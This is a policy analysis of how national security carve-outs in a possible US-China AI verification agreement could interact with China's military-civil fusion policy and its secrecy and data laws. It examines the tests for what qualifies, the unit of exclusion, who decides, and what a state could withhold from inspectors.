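# China's Military-Civil Fusion and the Breadth of National Security Carve-Outs in AI Agreements

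## National security carve-outs and China's military-civil fusion policy

A national security carve-out is a clause in an international agreement that lets a state exempt certain sites, firms or work from the agreement's declarations or inspections on security grounds. An agreement on artificial intelligence would probably need one, because the computers that train commercial AI models can also train military ones. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each serves the other. If a carve-out covers anything connected to national defence, and Party policy is that advanced technology in general should be connected to national defence, the carve-out might cover almost every AI developer in China.

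The difficulty is hypothetical for now because, as of December 2026, no agreement in force opens AI developers to foreign inspectors. China and the United States have so far agreed only on milder steps. One is a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They have also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, without saying how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

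### What inspectors would check

Most proposals for an inspected agreement start from chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so the work is fairly hard to hide and possible to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly that scale as its threshold and leaves smaller projects alone. Above the threshold, a state declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. Inspectors then confirm that the declared work is what the state claims, and make sure that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one.

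Much of this needs no exotic technology, at least in outline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that no chips leave unnoticed. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do, and inspectors re-run a sample of the registered jobs in a computing facility that both sides trust to check that the register is accurate. They then subtract the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that the register accounts for from the total available, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

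The rules could vary widely. Those listed by Baker and colleagues include tests for dangerous capabilities, halts on models that pose unmanageable risks, and limits on large models built for military purposes. To check compliance with nearly all of them, inspectors need to know what models, data and code the developer used. They would therefore need access to developers' records as well as their buildings.

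Proposals differ on how far verification should reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would gather the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes much more modest inspections, covering only the largest clusters and perhaps only randomly chosen chips and racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

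The records that prove compliance are also worth stealing, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and users' data. The same chips might also run a shopping assistant in the morning and analyse drone footage at night, so an inspector entitled to examine the shopping assistant could learn something about the drones. Similar reluctance held up arms control during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection. Baker and colleagues hope to ease this reluctance with devices that confirm a claim about a computing job without exposing the job itself. But they expect chip-based and device-based verification to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. A government that had to sign an agreement soon would have little to protect its secrets except a legal right to refuse inspection.

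That right removes a possible sign of violations. Baker and colleagues point out that where inspectors have a general right of access, a refusal could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Under a carve-out, a state can lawfully refuse access to excluded work, so the other side learns nothing from the refusal.

They also observe that a state that wanted to cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors make no checks at all in a carved-out cluster, where only whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services might still learn what happens. Excellent inspections elsewhere therefore cannot make up for a carve-out big enough for a large training run.

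### The four parts of a carve-out

Two clauses that are both called a "national security exclusion" can differ enormously in what they hide, so examining the parts of such a clause is more useful than arguing about whether to have one. The examples all use an invented company that runs a popular chatbot and owns 60,000 AI chips in three data centres. It also has one contract with the People's Liberation Army (the PLA, China's armed forces) to adapt a translation model for military use, which takes 200 chips for a week.

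The *qualifying test* is the rule that decides whether a developer, site or activity falls under the carve-out. The company's translation contract qualifies it if the treaty exempts any firm that supplies the armed forces, but not if the treaty exempts only firms whose work is mainly military. Drafters can also widen a test by accident. The notes to the draft treaty on superintelligence mention that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities, given the danger they could pose. An agreement that did so and also exempted military facilities would exempt the very data centres it was meant to inspect.

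Once a firm passes the test, an agreement must still specify how much of its computing is exempt from inspection. This *unit of exclusion* could be the whole firm, a site, a computing cluster or a single workload (one computing job). If the unit is the firm, all three of the company's data centres are exempt, which comes to about 130 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the unit is the workload, only the translation job is exempt, at about 34,000 chip-hours. With the same contract and the same test, the choice of unit changes the amount of hidden computing by a factor of nearly four thousand. The translation job is also far too small to interest inspectors who are looking for large training runs. Plenty of military AI may be like this, since, as Baker and colleagues note, small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications. A state whose secret workloads are that small gives up rather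 little by accepting the workload as the unit.

The third part is *who decides* whether an exclusion applies. Under a self-judging clause, the state that invokes the exclusion decides alone. Beijing could certify that the company's chatbot is vital to national defence, and the inspectors would have nobody to appeal to. The alternative is some form of review, such as a joint commission that hears the claim in confidence and can reject it. Of the four parts, this one has the most power to undo the others, because a government that judges its own claims can interpret even a narrow test as broadly as it wants.

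Finally, carve-outs differ in what they let a state withhold. A state might let inspectors count chips and check the register, and hold back only certain data, such as the PLA documents used to train the translation model. Accounting in chip-hours works well enough in that case. If the state declares a data centre but refuses entry, the accounting relies on a number that no inspector can confirm. If it leaves one of the company's data centres off its declaration altogether, the accounting fails entirely. Worse, if a satellite then detects the undeclared data centre, the other side cannot tell whether it is a violation or a lawful secret.

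A wide test for what counts as national security need not be disastrous if the carve-out applies to individual workloads and the state withholds only data. It is more worrying if the carve-out applies to larger units and the state can decide for itself what qualifies. Under China's military-civil fusion policy, a wide test would probably cover a great deal.

### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have wanted the civilian and defence economies to help each other since the end of the Mao era, though the direction of the help has changed. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced a strategy of civil-military integration. Deng wanted state-owned firms with military links to make civilian and dual-use goods, to help the civilian economy and reduce waste in the defence sector. Hu Jintao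 introduced the term "fusion" in 2007, urging the country to "take a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics" (as translated in The Wire China, 2024).

In 2015, under Xi Jinping, the policy became a national strategy, and its emphasis moved towards what civilians could do for the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues write that it aims to let the PLA draw on the technology and resources of the wider economy, and to make the defence industry more competitive by letting civilian firms bid for its work. *Comprehensive National Power Part 2* (Quam, 2025) describes a plan to fuse twelve sub-systems, six from the nominally civilian economy and six from national defence, into one national strategic system in which technology, money and skilled people move freely. If the strategy fully succeeded, there would be no civilian AI sector for a treaty's carve-out to separate from the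 military one.

In 2017, the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission to coordinate the policy, with Xi as its first director. The provinces then created commissions of their own.

The term "military-civil fusion" then began to disappear. The Five-Year Plan issued in 2016 used it at least ten times, by The Wire China's count, but neither the plan for 2021 to 2025 nor the plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in March 2026, mentions it. The premier's annual report to the legislature had used the term since 2014 but omitted it in 2020, as Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an essay in The Diplomat written after the newest plan came out.

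Companies also became reluctant to mention military-civil fusion. The Wire China found at least 18 listed companies that had taken money from the state's military-civil fusion investment fund and then, in their shareholder reports, deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name or replaced them with asterisks.

The policy almost certainly continued as the name fell out of use. The Party Charter still lists fusion among the strategies the Party must carry out. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* also points to provincial commissions still working in 2025, and to a naval research laboratory that dropped "fusion" from its name but continued the same projects. Liza Tobin, China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China that American officials had talked about the term so much that "we made it radioactive". McFaul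 and colleagues call the reasons for the term's decline unclear, but hold that Beijing's goals for the defence sector remain consistent.

The phrase "integrated national strategic system", Xi's stated aim for fusion, has meanwhile largely replaced "military-civil fusion". IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* treats the integrated system as fusion's successor. Similar wording appears in the new plan, where Chapter 56 is titled "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities" in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The chapter's commitments closely describe fusion without using the word. The government undertakes to improve the channel through which the military adopts frontier science and technology from the civilian side, and to ensure that all major infrastructure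 meets national defence requirements.

None of this shows that fusion works. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, reads the same chapter partly as an admission of slow progress. The government keeps promising "green channels" for civilian technology, which suggests that the ordinary channels are not open, and Tang reports that civilian firms often remain shut out of the defence supply chain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, made by both Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo at the height of the US campaign, that Chinese companies must share their technology with the military. A qualifying test could depend on what the Party wants from the economy as a whole or on what a particular AI company does for the PLA, which are separate matters.

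Companies have hidden their fusion ties because Washington punishes firms that have them. An AI agreement with a national security carve-out would reverse that incentive, because the same ties would protect firms from inspection. A developer that now replaces a name with asterisks in its shareholder report might then choose to disclose it. The ties now on public record could therefore be a poor guide to how many firms would claim them under an agreement.

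### The question in two halves

The first half of the question is whether nearly any Chinese developer would qualify. Beijing could cite much of its own policy to support a broad exclusion. Chapter 56 alone might be enough if a commercial data centre counts as major infrastructure, which Beijing would decide for itself under a self-judging clause. Far fewer developers would qualify under a test based on what a given cluster was actually computing. The answer depends on the carve-out's wording and on facts about Chinese firms and Chinese law.

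China's most likely counterpart in an AI agreement is the United States, whose own leading AI companies also work for the military. It could hardly demand that every Chinese firm with an army contract stay open to inspection without exposing its own firms. The natural compromise is a reciprocal exclusion that both sides may use on the same written terms. Whether the United States would accept such a clause depends on whether it values protecting its own secrets more than learning China's.

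## How fusion policy ties AI firms and universities to the military

Party documents describe the whole Chinese economy as a resource for national defence, but a company's tie to the PLA is usually something ordinary, such as a contract, a licence or an investor. Companies enter most of these arrangements by choice. They cannot refuse a Party committee or the duties that security law places on everybody, but neither necessarily leads to work for the armed forces. A qualifying test based on legal duties would cover every company in China, far more than one based on contracts.

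### Selling to the military

The simplest tie begins when a PLA unit publishes a tender. According to Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, the military now runs official online platforms for tenders and has added catalogues of the equipment it wants and pricing rules for civilian contractors. Bidding is voluntary, and the winning firm supplies a product or service, usually for a small payment. The later benefits may be worth more than that payment. McFaul and colleagues describe public tenders as a way into invitation-only and single-supplier contracts, where margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market. Registered suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation.

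The PLA's award notices are probably the best public evidence of who does military AI work, since they name the winner and often the price. But the PLA does not publish its classified contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer that never appears in the notices does no military work or only classified work.

Firms that want to work on weapons also need official approval. A Chinese policy document translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists three parallel approvals: a licence for weapons research and production, a qualification as an equipment manufacturer, and a secrecy qualification for handling classified work. The number a firm needs depends on how sensitive the contract is, according to *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, another policy CSET translated. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the military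 share responsibility for reviews.

The firm starts this process itself, and it may have to give up a good deal. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences at that time, even if the investors came from Hong Kong or Macau. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. A large technology company with shareholders all over the world would often have found it easier to stay out.

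According to CNAS, about 1,000 private firms held the weapons licence in 2016. Liao and Arostegui say that about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers in 2019 and that the number has grown since. A licence is fairly good evidence that a firm at least intends to do military work. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it does no such work, because many military contracts don't require a licence and private firms can also do weapons work as partners of established defence companies.

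The record is also harder to interpret because many supposedly private firms in sensitive sectors are subsidiaries of state conglomerates, as Liao and Arostegui point out. China Far East International Tendering presented itself as a civilian contractor, although it belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. The connection drew public attention in 2024, when the company was implicated in a major leak of classified information while handling procurement for a PLA unit.

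### Investors, industrial zones and joint laboratories

A state guidance fund combines government money with commercial capital to invest in industries the government favours. CNAS counted more than 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. Firms can turn the money down, and those that accept it give up shares in return. The money may not reach the firms that fusion is supposed to help. Some funds appear to have left money unspent or claimed more than they raised, and others may have passed their money back to the state-owned defence industry.

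Such investments appear in shareholder registers and annual reports, unless the company has replaced the fund's name with asterisks. They do not always show that a company does military work, since a fund could hold an identical stake in one that sells only to hospitals. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker whose founder came from a state aircraft design institute, received large investments from two provincial-level governments. It also sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, which McFaul and colleagues call one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying a whole weapons system.

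Fusion funds are only one of many ways the state supports technology companies. In 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, counted 18 instruments through which the Party-state sets priorities, directs money and disciplines firms. A qualifying test that included any state backing would therefore cover many companies besides military suppliers.

Fusion industrial zones work in much the same way, but offer premises instead of capital. According to Liao and Arostegui, the government had set up more than 30 industrial demonstration bases by 2022, with tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure to draw civilian firms into the defence supply chain. Firms choose whether to move in, and those that do can be identified by their business address. One tenant of the Zhongguancun Military-Civil Fusion Industrial Park in Beijing, Magicode, makes virtual combat simulations and advertises that several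 branches of the PLA use them. Other tenants may have come only for the tax breaks, so an address in a zone does not prove that a firm works for the military.

Joint laboratories are a closer tie, because the firm's own researchers work with a defence partner. The firm contributes expertise and presumably gains a route to military customers. Baidu, for example, set up a laboratory with CETC that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. The partners often announce the laboratory but then publish little about its work, so an announcement can show that a tie exists without indicating how much computing the laboratory uses.

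Larger partnerships are harder to classify. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes two dozen national innovation consortia, led by state-owned enterprises, with universities and private firms among their core members. Their fields include industrial software and computing-power networks, which have many civilian uses. Membership would show that a company takes part in national technology policy, but not that it builds anything for the PLA. A private firm may also find it harder to decline an invitation from a central state-owned enterprise than to ignore a tender posted online.

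### Party committees and legal duties

The Party Charter calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, including private firms. A company can't realistically refuse to host one. It provides time and space for the organisation's activities, and may gain political connections in return. The Five-Year Plan issued in March 2026 promises to improve the quality of "Party-building" in private firms, so the pressure on them will probably increase.

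However, Party committees do not give the Party complete control. Kania and Laskai cite studies in which even state-owned enterprises did not always follow Party orders, and often complied only symbolically when they did. Among private firms, the best predictor of compliance was whether the chief executive or board had political connections. Party committees are also not military bodies, and nearly every large Chinese company has one, so the presence of a committee does not distinguish military suppliers from other companies.

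Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law also obliges citizens, enterprises and other organisations to safeguard national security, which the Party defines to include economic and technological security. The 1997 National Defence Law already provided for legal action against anyone who refused to perform "national defense obligations". Kania and Laskai consider this wording vague enough that it could be used to compel help with military technology, though neither law explicitly requires such help.

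The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more specific, requiring organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under this law, an intelligence agency initiates the request, and the company has no clear legal way to decline. Because of the secrecy requirement, the request is unlikely to appear in any public record.

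The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 comes closest to letting the state commandeer an AI company's computers. Local governments can requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises only if the state has decided to mobilise and official reserves fall short. Owners must then hand them over, and the government compensates them for direct losses. A commercial data centre would almost certainly be eligible. Peacetime duties under the law are mostly about preparation, so a mobilisation plan might list a data centre for years without the PLA using any of its chips.

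None of these laws makes ordinary participation in fusion compulsory. China's legislature had a draft law on military-civil fusion by 2018, and Liao and Arostegui report that it was still unpublished in January 2026. According to CNAS, Chinese experts have complained that fusion lacks an adequate legal basis.

Companies have also resisted official demands. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first hesitated and then printed the data out on paper, which made it much less useful. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank data for its credit-scoring programme. These cases show that Chinese companies can stall, but they are limited evidence because they all date from before 2021 and defying a central bank is probably safer than defying an intelligence agency.

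### Universities

Chinese universities are more deeply involved in defence work than Chinese companies. CNAS estimated that several hundred universities receive military funding, teach military students, or carry out defence research, while most companies had no known deep involvement. The state also runs nearly all the leading universities, so their presidents are in a poor position to turn down a defence role, even if an individual professor can turn down a project.

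The Seven Sons of National Defence have the strongest ties. This group of public universities includes Beihang University in Beijing and Harbin Institute of Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises them, whereas most leading universities answer to the Ministry of Education. They get state money and privileged access to defence projects, and they supply research and trained engineers. All seven won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, and McFaul and colleagues emphasise that the work was applied as well as basic science. Harbin Engineering University, for instance, won a contract to develop a model for swarms of underwater drones. The Seven Sons would qualify for a carve-out under almost any test, although they also teach and research many civilian subjects.

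The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a civilian state body, but the same study found that it won more of the PLA's AI contracts than any other research institution. It consists of many institutes that bid separately. Its Institute of Automation works on computer vision and robots, and holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. Other institutes have no obvious military work. A carve-out for the whole academy would hide all of its institutes, whereas one for particular laboratories or workloads could leave most of the academy open.

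Under "joint construction", the defence industry regulator supports a civilian university alongside its usual supervisor. Some civilian universities also run national defence laboratories, often with money from departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, cited a Chinese journal on secrecy in reporting in 2026 that more than 150 universities had obtained credentials for classified weapons research by 2017.

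The Australian Strategic Policy Institute has used records of these formal arrangements to rate the risk that universities' defence links pose, but the records are incomplete. McFaul and colleagues found 51 universities that had won at least two AI contracts from the PLA. Of these universities, 14 were rated only "medium" or "low" risk and eight were missing from the institute's tracker. East China Normal University, rated "low", won a contract for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. A test based on a university's formal status would therefore miss some military work and cover a great deal of civilian research at the universities it included.

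### The dispute over how well fusion works

Some American officials have described fusion as a system that can already call on any Chinese company. Mike Pence claimed that companies must share technology "by law and presidential fiat." General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Google's work in China could bring "direct benefit" to the Chinese military even if its partners were civilian. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* (2025) focuses more on institutions, describing a ten-year project, complete by October 2025, to fuse economic planning, security strategy and technological control under Xi's direct authority. If so, the Party's ability to enlist more firms matters more than which firms currently supply the PLA.

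Kania and Laskai object that fusion is mostly an aspiration. If the Party could order companies to cooperate, it would hardly need decades of reforms and billions of dollars in incentives. They accept that the state can force a company to hand over a particular technology if it wants that technology badly enough. But a modern weapon has thousands of suppliers, and the state can't coerce all of them into working well together. They also cite a Chinese estimate from 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles. State-owned conglomerates kept most of the business, and companies such as Baidu and Alibaba risked losing foreign markets if they took it on.

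Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was also cautious. In a 2021 ChinaFile discussion to which Kania also contributed, he thought it was too early to say definitively what fusion was, let alone what it had achieved.

Both scholars have since given the policy more weight. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) describes fusion's successor, which he calls National Strategic Integration, as broader and bolder, and as part of an effort to prepare the whole economy for possible war. In December 2024, for example, 14 ministries called for stronger emergency communications for "extreme circumstances". But Cheung calls the new policy opaque and "still in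 its infancy", much as he described the old one.

More recent evidence counts against the claim that the law makes every company share its technology. The fusion law is still unpublished, and the military is still trying to attract suppliers. Tang notes that the PLA's own newspaper complained in 2019 of slow or stalled progress in some regions, and that officials were still simplifying the qualification process in 2025. The current Five-Year Plan adds another fix, a process for submitting military requirements to civilian planners.

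Kania and Laskai's point about entrenched state suppliers has also held up fairly well. According to Liao and Arostegui, ten conglomerates still dominate the defence industry, and their executives hold ranks that give them influence over the officials who buy from them. In AI, the average contract that state-owned enterprises won in 2023 and 2024 was worth more than four times the average for firms that reported no state ownership. These newer firms won about as large a share of their recorded bids as state-owned enterprises did (61 percent against 63 percent), but this is weaker evidence of fair competition than it looks because the notices list only the three most competitive bids for each contract.

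The 2 percent figure has held up less well, at least for AI. Nearly three-quarters of the repeat suppliers that McFaul and colleagues studied were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. This doesn't strictly contradict the older estimate, because the 2 percent was a share of all private high-tech firms, while the three-quarters is a share of firms and institutions that sell AI to the PLA. China has so many private technology companies that a small fraction of them could easily make up most of the PLA's AI suppliers. McFaul and colleagues leave open whether fusion policy caused the high share of nontraditional vendors, since the private technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

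It is less clear whether private firms still avoid military work to protect their foreign business. US sanctions have probably weakened that motive for sanctioned companies, which have less foreign business left to lose. But most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the Georgetown study were not under US sanctions, and companies that disguise a fusion fund's name probably still care what foreigners think.

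Revised rules on military equipment research, covering areas such as quality, costs and confidentiality, took effect in March 2025, Naval Technology reported. Tang expects the latest regulations to leave less room for superficial compliance, and thinks progress on fusion could exceed expectations if the government carries out the new plan. Liao and Arostegui are more doubtful. They point to weak oversight, including by the military representatives who supervise contractors. About 80 percent of these representatives were contract civilians by 2022, and many had little grasp of military procedures.

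Kania and Laskai seem closer to the truth about what most companies do in ordinary times, while the American officials seem closer about what the state could extract from a particular company in an emergency. Whether fusion succeeds is a poor guide to how much a carve-out could cover. A firm that produces useless software under a PLA contract has still worked for the PLA, and Beijing could cite that contract to claim the carve-out even if fusion had not made the military stronger.

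### Military work, possible orders and ordinary regulation

For a carve-out, it matters a great deal whether a firm does military work, could be ordered to do it, or merely answers to a regulator with defence duties. A government can document military work. It could show a review body a contract, licence or laboratory agreement, in confidence if necessary, and the reviewers could ask which computers the work uses.

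Showing that a company could be given an order requires no such evidence. The security, intelligence and mobilisation laws apply to every company in China, so a test based on them would exempt every AI developer there, including those that have never dealt with the PLA. The exemption would also be permanent, because no company can escape the mobilisation law by refusing military customers.

Regulation is the easiest of these to mistake for a military tie, mainly because one ministry, MIIT, oversees both civilian technology and the defence industry. It regulates telecommunications, software and electronics, and any company that runs a commercial internet service in China is likely to need its permission. It also oversees the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which oversees China's defence industries (Zhao, 2017, *Private firms to get more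 military contracts*) and runs the weapons research licences.

MIIT's contacts with technology companies are similarly ambiguous. In November 2025, it named Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, as vice chair of a new national body for humanoid robots, according to War on the Rocks. The ministry also awards the "Little Giant" label to promising small firms, and the Pentagon has treated that label as grounds for listing companies as military. Neither the appointment nor the label involves making anything for the armed forces. But if a treaty exempted firms "affiliated with the defence authorities", Beijing could argue that a link to MIIT was enough to qualify.

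Suppose the invented chatbot company finishes its week of translation work for the PLA and never takes another military contract. Its exemption would lapse under a test based on current military work, but a test based on possible orders or on MIIT's supervision could keep all three of its data centres closed to inspectors for as long as the company existed.

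## What Chinese secrecy law allows the state to withhold from foreign inspectors

Chinese law already bars foreigners from seeing state secrets without permission. An AI agreement could exempt state secrets as each party's own law defines them. Both governments might find that clause easy to accept, since neither would have to change its law or explain what it was hiding. How much China could withhold under the clause would then depend on how its officials classify information as a state secret.

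### How information becomes a state secret

The Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988, and the legislature last revised it in February 2024. Under Article 2, as translated in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a matter is a state secret if it has "a vital bearing on national security and interests", officials have identified it as a state secret through legal procedures, and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period. Because of the second condition, information can be extremely sensitive without being a state secret. A company that wanted to withhold its training logs from an inspector on these grounds would need an official decision classifying them.

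Article 13 lists the subjects that can be secret: major state policy, national defence, foreign affairs, the economy and society, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigations. The national secrecy authority can add other subjects. Information on any of them qualifies only if leaking it could harm national security and interests. AI research could fit fairly easily under defence, science or the economy. The science ministry's *Provisions on Scientific and Technological Secrecy* (2015), issued jointly with the secrecy authority, cover research plans and projects as well as results. A state-funded training run could therefore produce a secret before the PLA had any use for it.

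To classify an item under these broad categories, officials look it up in a list for their sector, which gives its secrecy level, how long it may stay secret and who may know it. The State Secrecy Bureau, which administers the law, draws up the civilian lists, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission draws up the military ones. The bureau's *Provisions on Classifying State Secrets* (2025) allow a list itself to be secret. Officials could therefore tell an inspector that a training log was on a secret list and lawfully decline to show the list.

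The employee who handles the material proposes a classification, and the head of the organisation, or someone the head has designated, approves it. Material is classified as top secret, secret or confidential depending on whether a leak would do extremely serious, serious or ordinary harm, and it normally stays classified for at most 30, 20 or 10 years respectively. The Chinese text reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) allows central and provincial bodies to use all three levels and city-level bodies to use the lower two, while other bodies need delegated authority.

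WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, objects to this delegation. It interprets the revised Article 17 as letting lower bodies decide what is secret when, for example, time is short, which would leave companies unsure what they may disclose. The State Secrecy Bureau's later provisions are somewhat more reassuring. They require delegations to be in writing, usually limit them to five years, and bar recipients from passing the authority on. The special route that worried WilmerHale is mainly for bodies that have no clear superior or whose secrets span several sectors, but it also covers any other case where the secrecy authorities think it necessary. A body can apply for ordinary delegation once it averages six new secrets a year, which is a low threshold.

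A private AI company without delegated authority cannot classify its own records from scratch, but if it takes on secret work, it can classify derivatively, which requires no authority. Anything that summarises, compiles or elaborates an existing secret takes on that secret's classification level. If the invented chatbot company adapted its translation model using secret PLA documents, the adapted model would probably be secret too, because a model trained on documents arguably summarises them. The chatbot would stay unclassified as long as nobody trained it on the same material.

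The 2025 provisions also direct officials to classify as little as possible, and forbid them to classify commercial secrets or anything already lawfully public. Most of a developer's training methods are commercial secrets, so on paper they should not be classified.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets". Article 64 defines these as matters that a body produces or obtains while performing its functions and that would have some adverse effect if leaked, but are not state secrets. The law firm WilmerHale fears that the term could stretch to cover ordinary business research. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, treats most of the revision as modernisation in *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, but singles out this category as new and poorly defined.

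The duty to protect work secrets falls on state organs and organisations that handle state secrets, so it would be hard to apply it to an ordinary developer's logs. A ministry's file on the developer is much more likely to count as a work secret. If inspectors wanted to check a company's declaration against the records of the ministry that licenses it, the ministry could refuse even though the records had not been classified.

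### Classifying material after a request

The State Council's *Implementing Regulations for the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) require officials to classify a secret at the moment it arises. But neither the law nor the rules under it forbid officials to classify material later, and the rules provide several ways of doing so. Officials could therefore classify a log after an inspector requests it.

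If a higher body finds that a lower one mistakenly left material unclassified, it can classify the material itself. The officials responsible may also face discipline, which gives them a personal reason to classify material late rather than let a foreigner read it. The same rules punish classifying too much, but keeping a log secret unnecessarily seldom causes a scandal.

The regulations also cover material that fits the law's broad categories but appears on no list, which probably includes much AI work. An organisation must protect such material immediately and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authority then has ten working days to decide whether it is secret. Chinese law could therefore require a company to refuse an inspector for about four weeks, which is long enough to matter if the inspector suspects that somebody is altering the logs.

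Compiling information for inspectors could also make it secret. Under the 2025 provisions, data that is harmless item by item may need protection once combined at sufficient scale or precision. The number of chips in one commercial data centre is an ordinary business record, but a register of every large AI cluster in China, with locations and capacities, might qualify as a state secret. Most proposals for an AI agreement would have China declare something very similar to such a register.

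In at least one reported case, Chinese officials classified information after a company had bought it. In 2005, the American geologist Xue Feng helped the consulting firm IHS buy a database of more than 32,000 Chinese oil wells and prospecting sites. *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010), by CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, cites a report by the prisoner advocacy group Dui Hua that officials classified the database only after the sale. A Beijing court sentenced Xue to eight years in prison in 2010 for trafficking in state secrets. Xue and IHS both said they had believed the database was a commercial product, according to DW's *US geologist 'freed from jail in China'*.

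The case predates the 2025 rule against classifying commercial secrets, which might help a defendant today, though perhaps not much. Most of the wells belonged to a state oil company, and CECC points out that separate rules treat some commercial secrets of centrally owned enterprises as state secrets. A private AI developer is further from the state than PetroChina, but a state-owned cloud provider or a university laboratory may not be.

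An inspector who thought a classification was excessive could not appeal to an independent body. The national or provincial secrecy authority settles disputes, and CECC reports that Chinese courts cannot question an agency's decision to classify. A treaty clause that exempted state secrets as defined by national law would therefore be self-judging in effect, even without a provision on who decides.

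### What the other security laws would add

Much of what an AI inspector wants would never become a state secret, so the Data Security Law of 2021 would probably matter more often than secrecy law. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, and grades it by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. According to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), ministries and regions list "important data" in catalogues. "Core national data", which gets stricter protection, covers whatever bears on national security, the vital parts of the economy, people's basic welfare or major public interests. State secrets and military data fall under separate rules.

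Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement institutions without official approval. In serious cases, a company that does so faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan and may have to suspend business. The article might not apply to an international inspectorate, which is arguably neither a court nor a law enforcement body. It is more likely to apply to inspectors from an American government department. Even then, the article doesn't forbid cooperation, because its first sentence provides for Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

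The export rules apply no matter who requests the data. Under Article 31, operators of critical information infrastructure must follow the Cybersecurity Law when they send important data abroad, and other companies must follow the internet regulator's measures. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) records that the legislature amended that law in October 2025. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, explains that restricted data may need approval from the competent authorities before it leaves the country. A company that unlawfully sends important data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan.

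The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, is vaguer and probably more frightening. It bans the transfer of any information related to national security, according to the news report *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law* (2023). Allen & Overy's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* (2023) warns that giving such material to parties abroad can be illegal even if it is not marked secret.

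These laws would affect each kind of request differently. Requests for training logs would mostly fall under the Data Security Law. If a catalogue listed the logs as important data, the inspector might still be able to read them in the company's office, but would need approval to take copies out of China. This would obstruct the plan to re-run a sample of registered jobs in a computing facility that both sides trust, unless that facility was in China. If the logs described work for the PLA, the State Secrets Law or the military's own data rules would apply instead, and keeping the logs in China would not remove the obstacle, because the State Secrets Law also restricts disclosure to foreign organisations based there.

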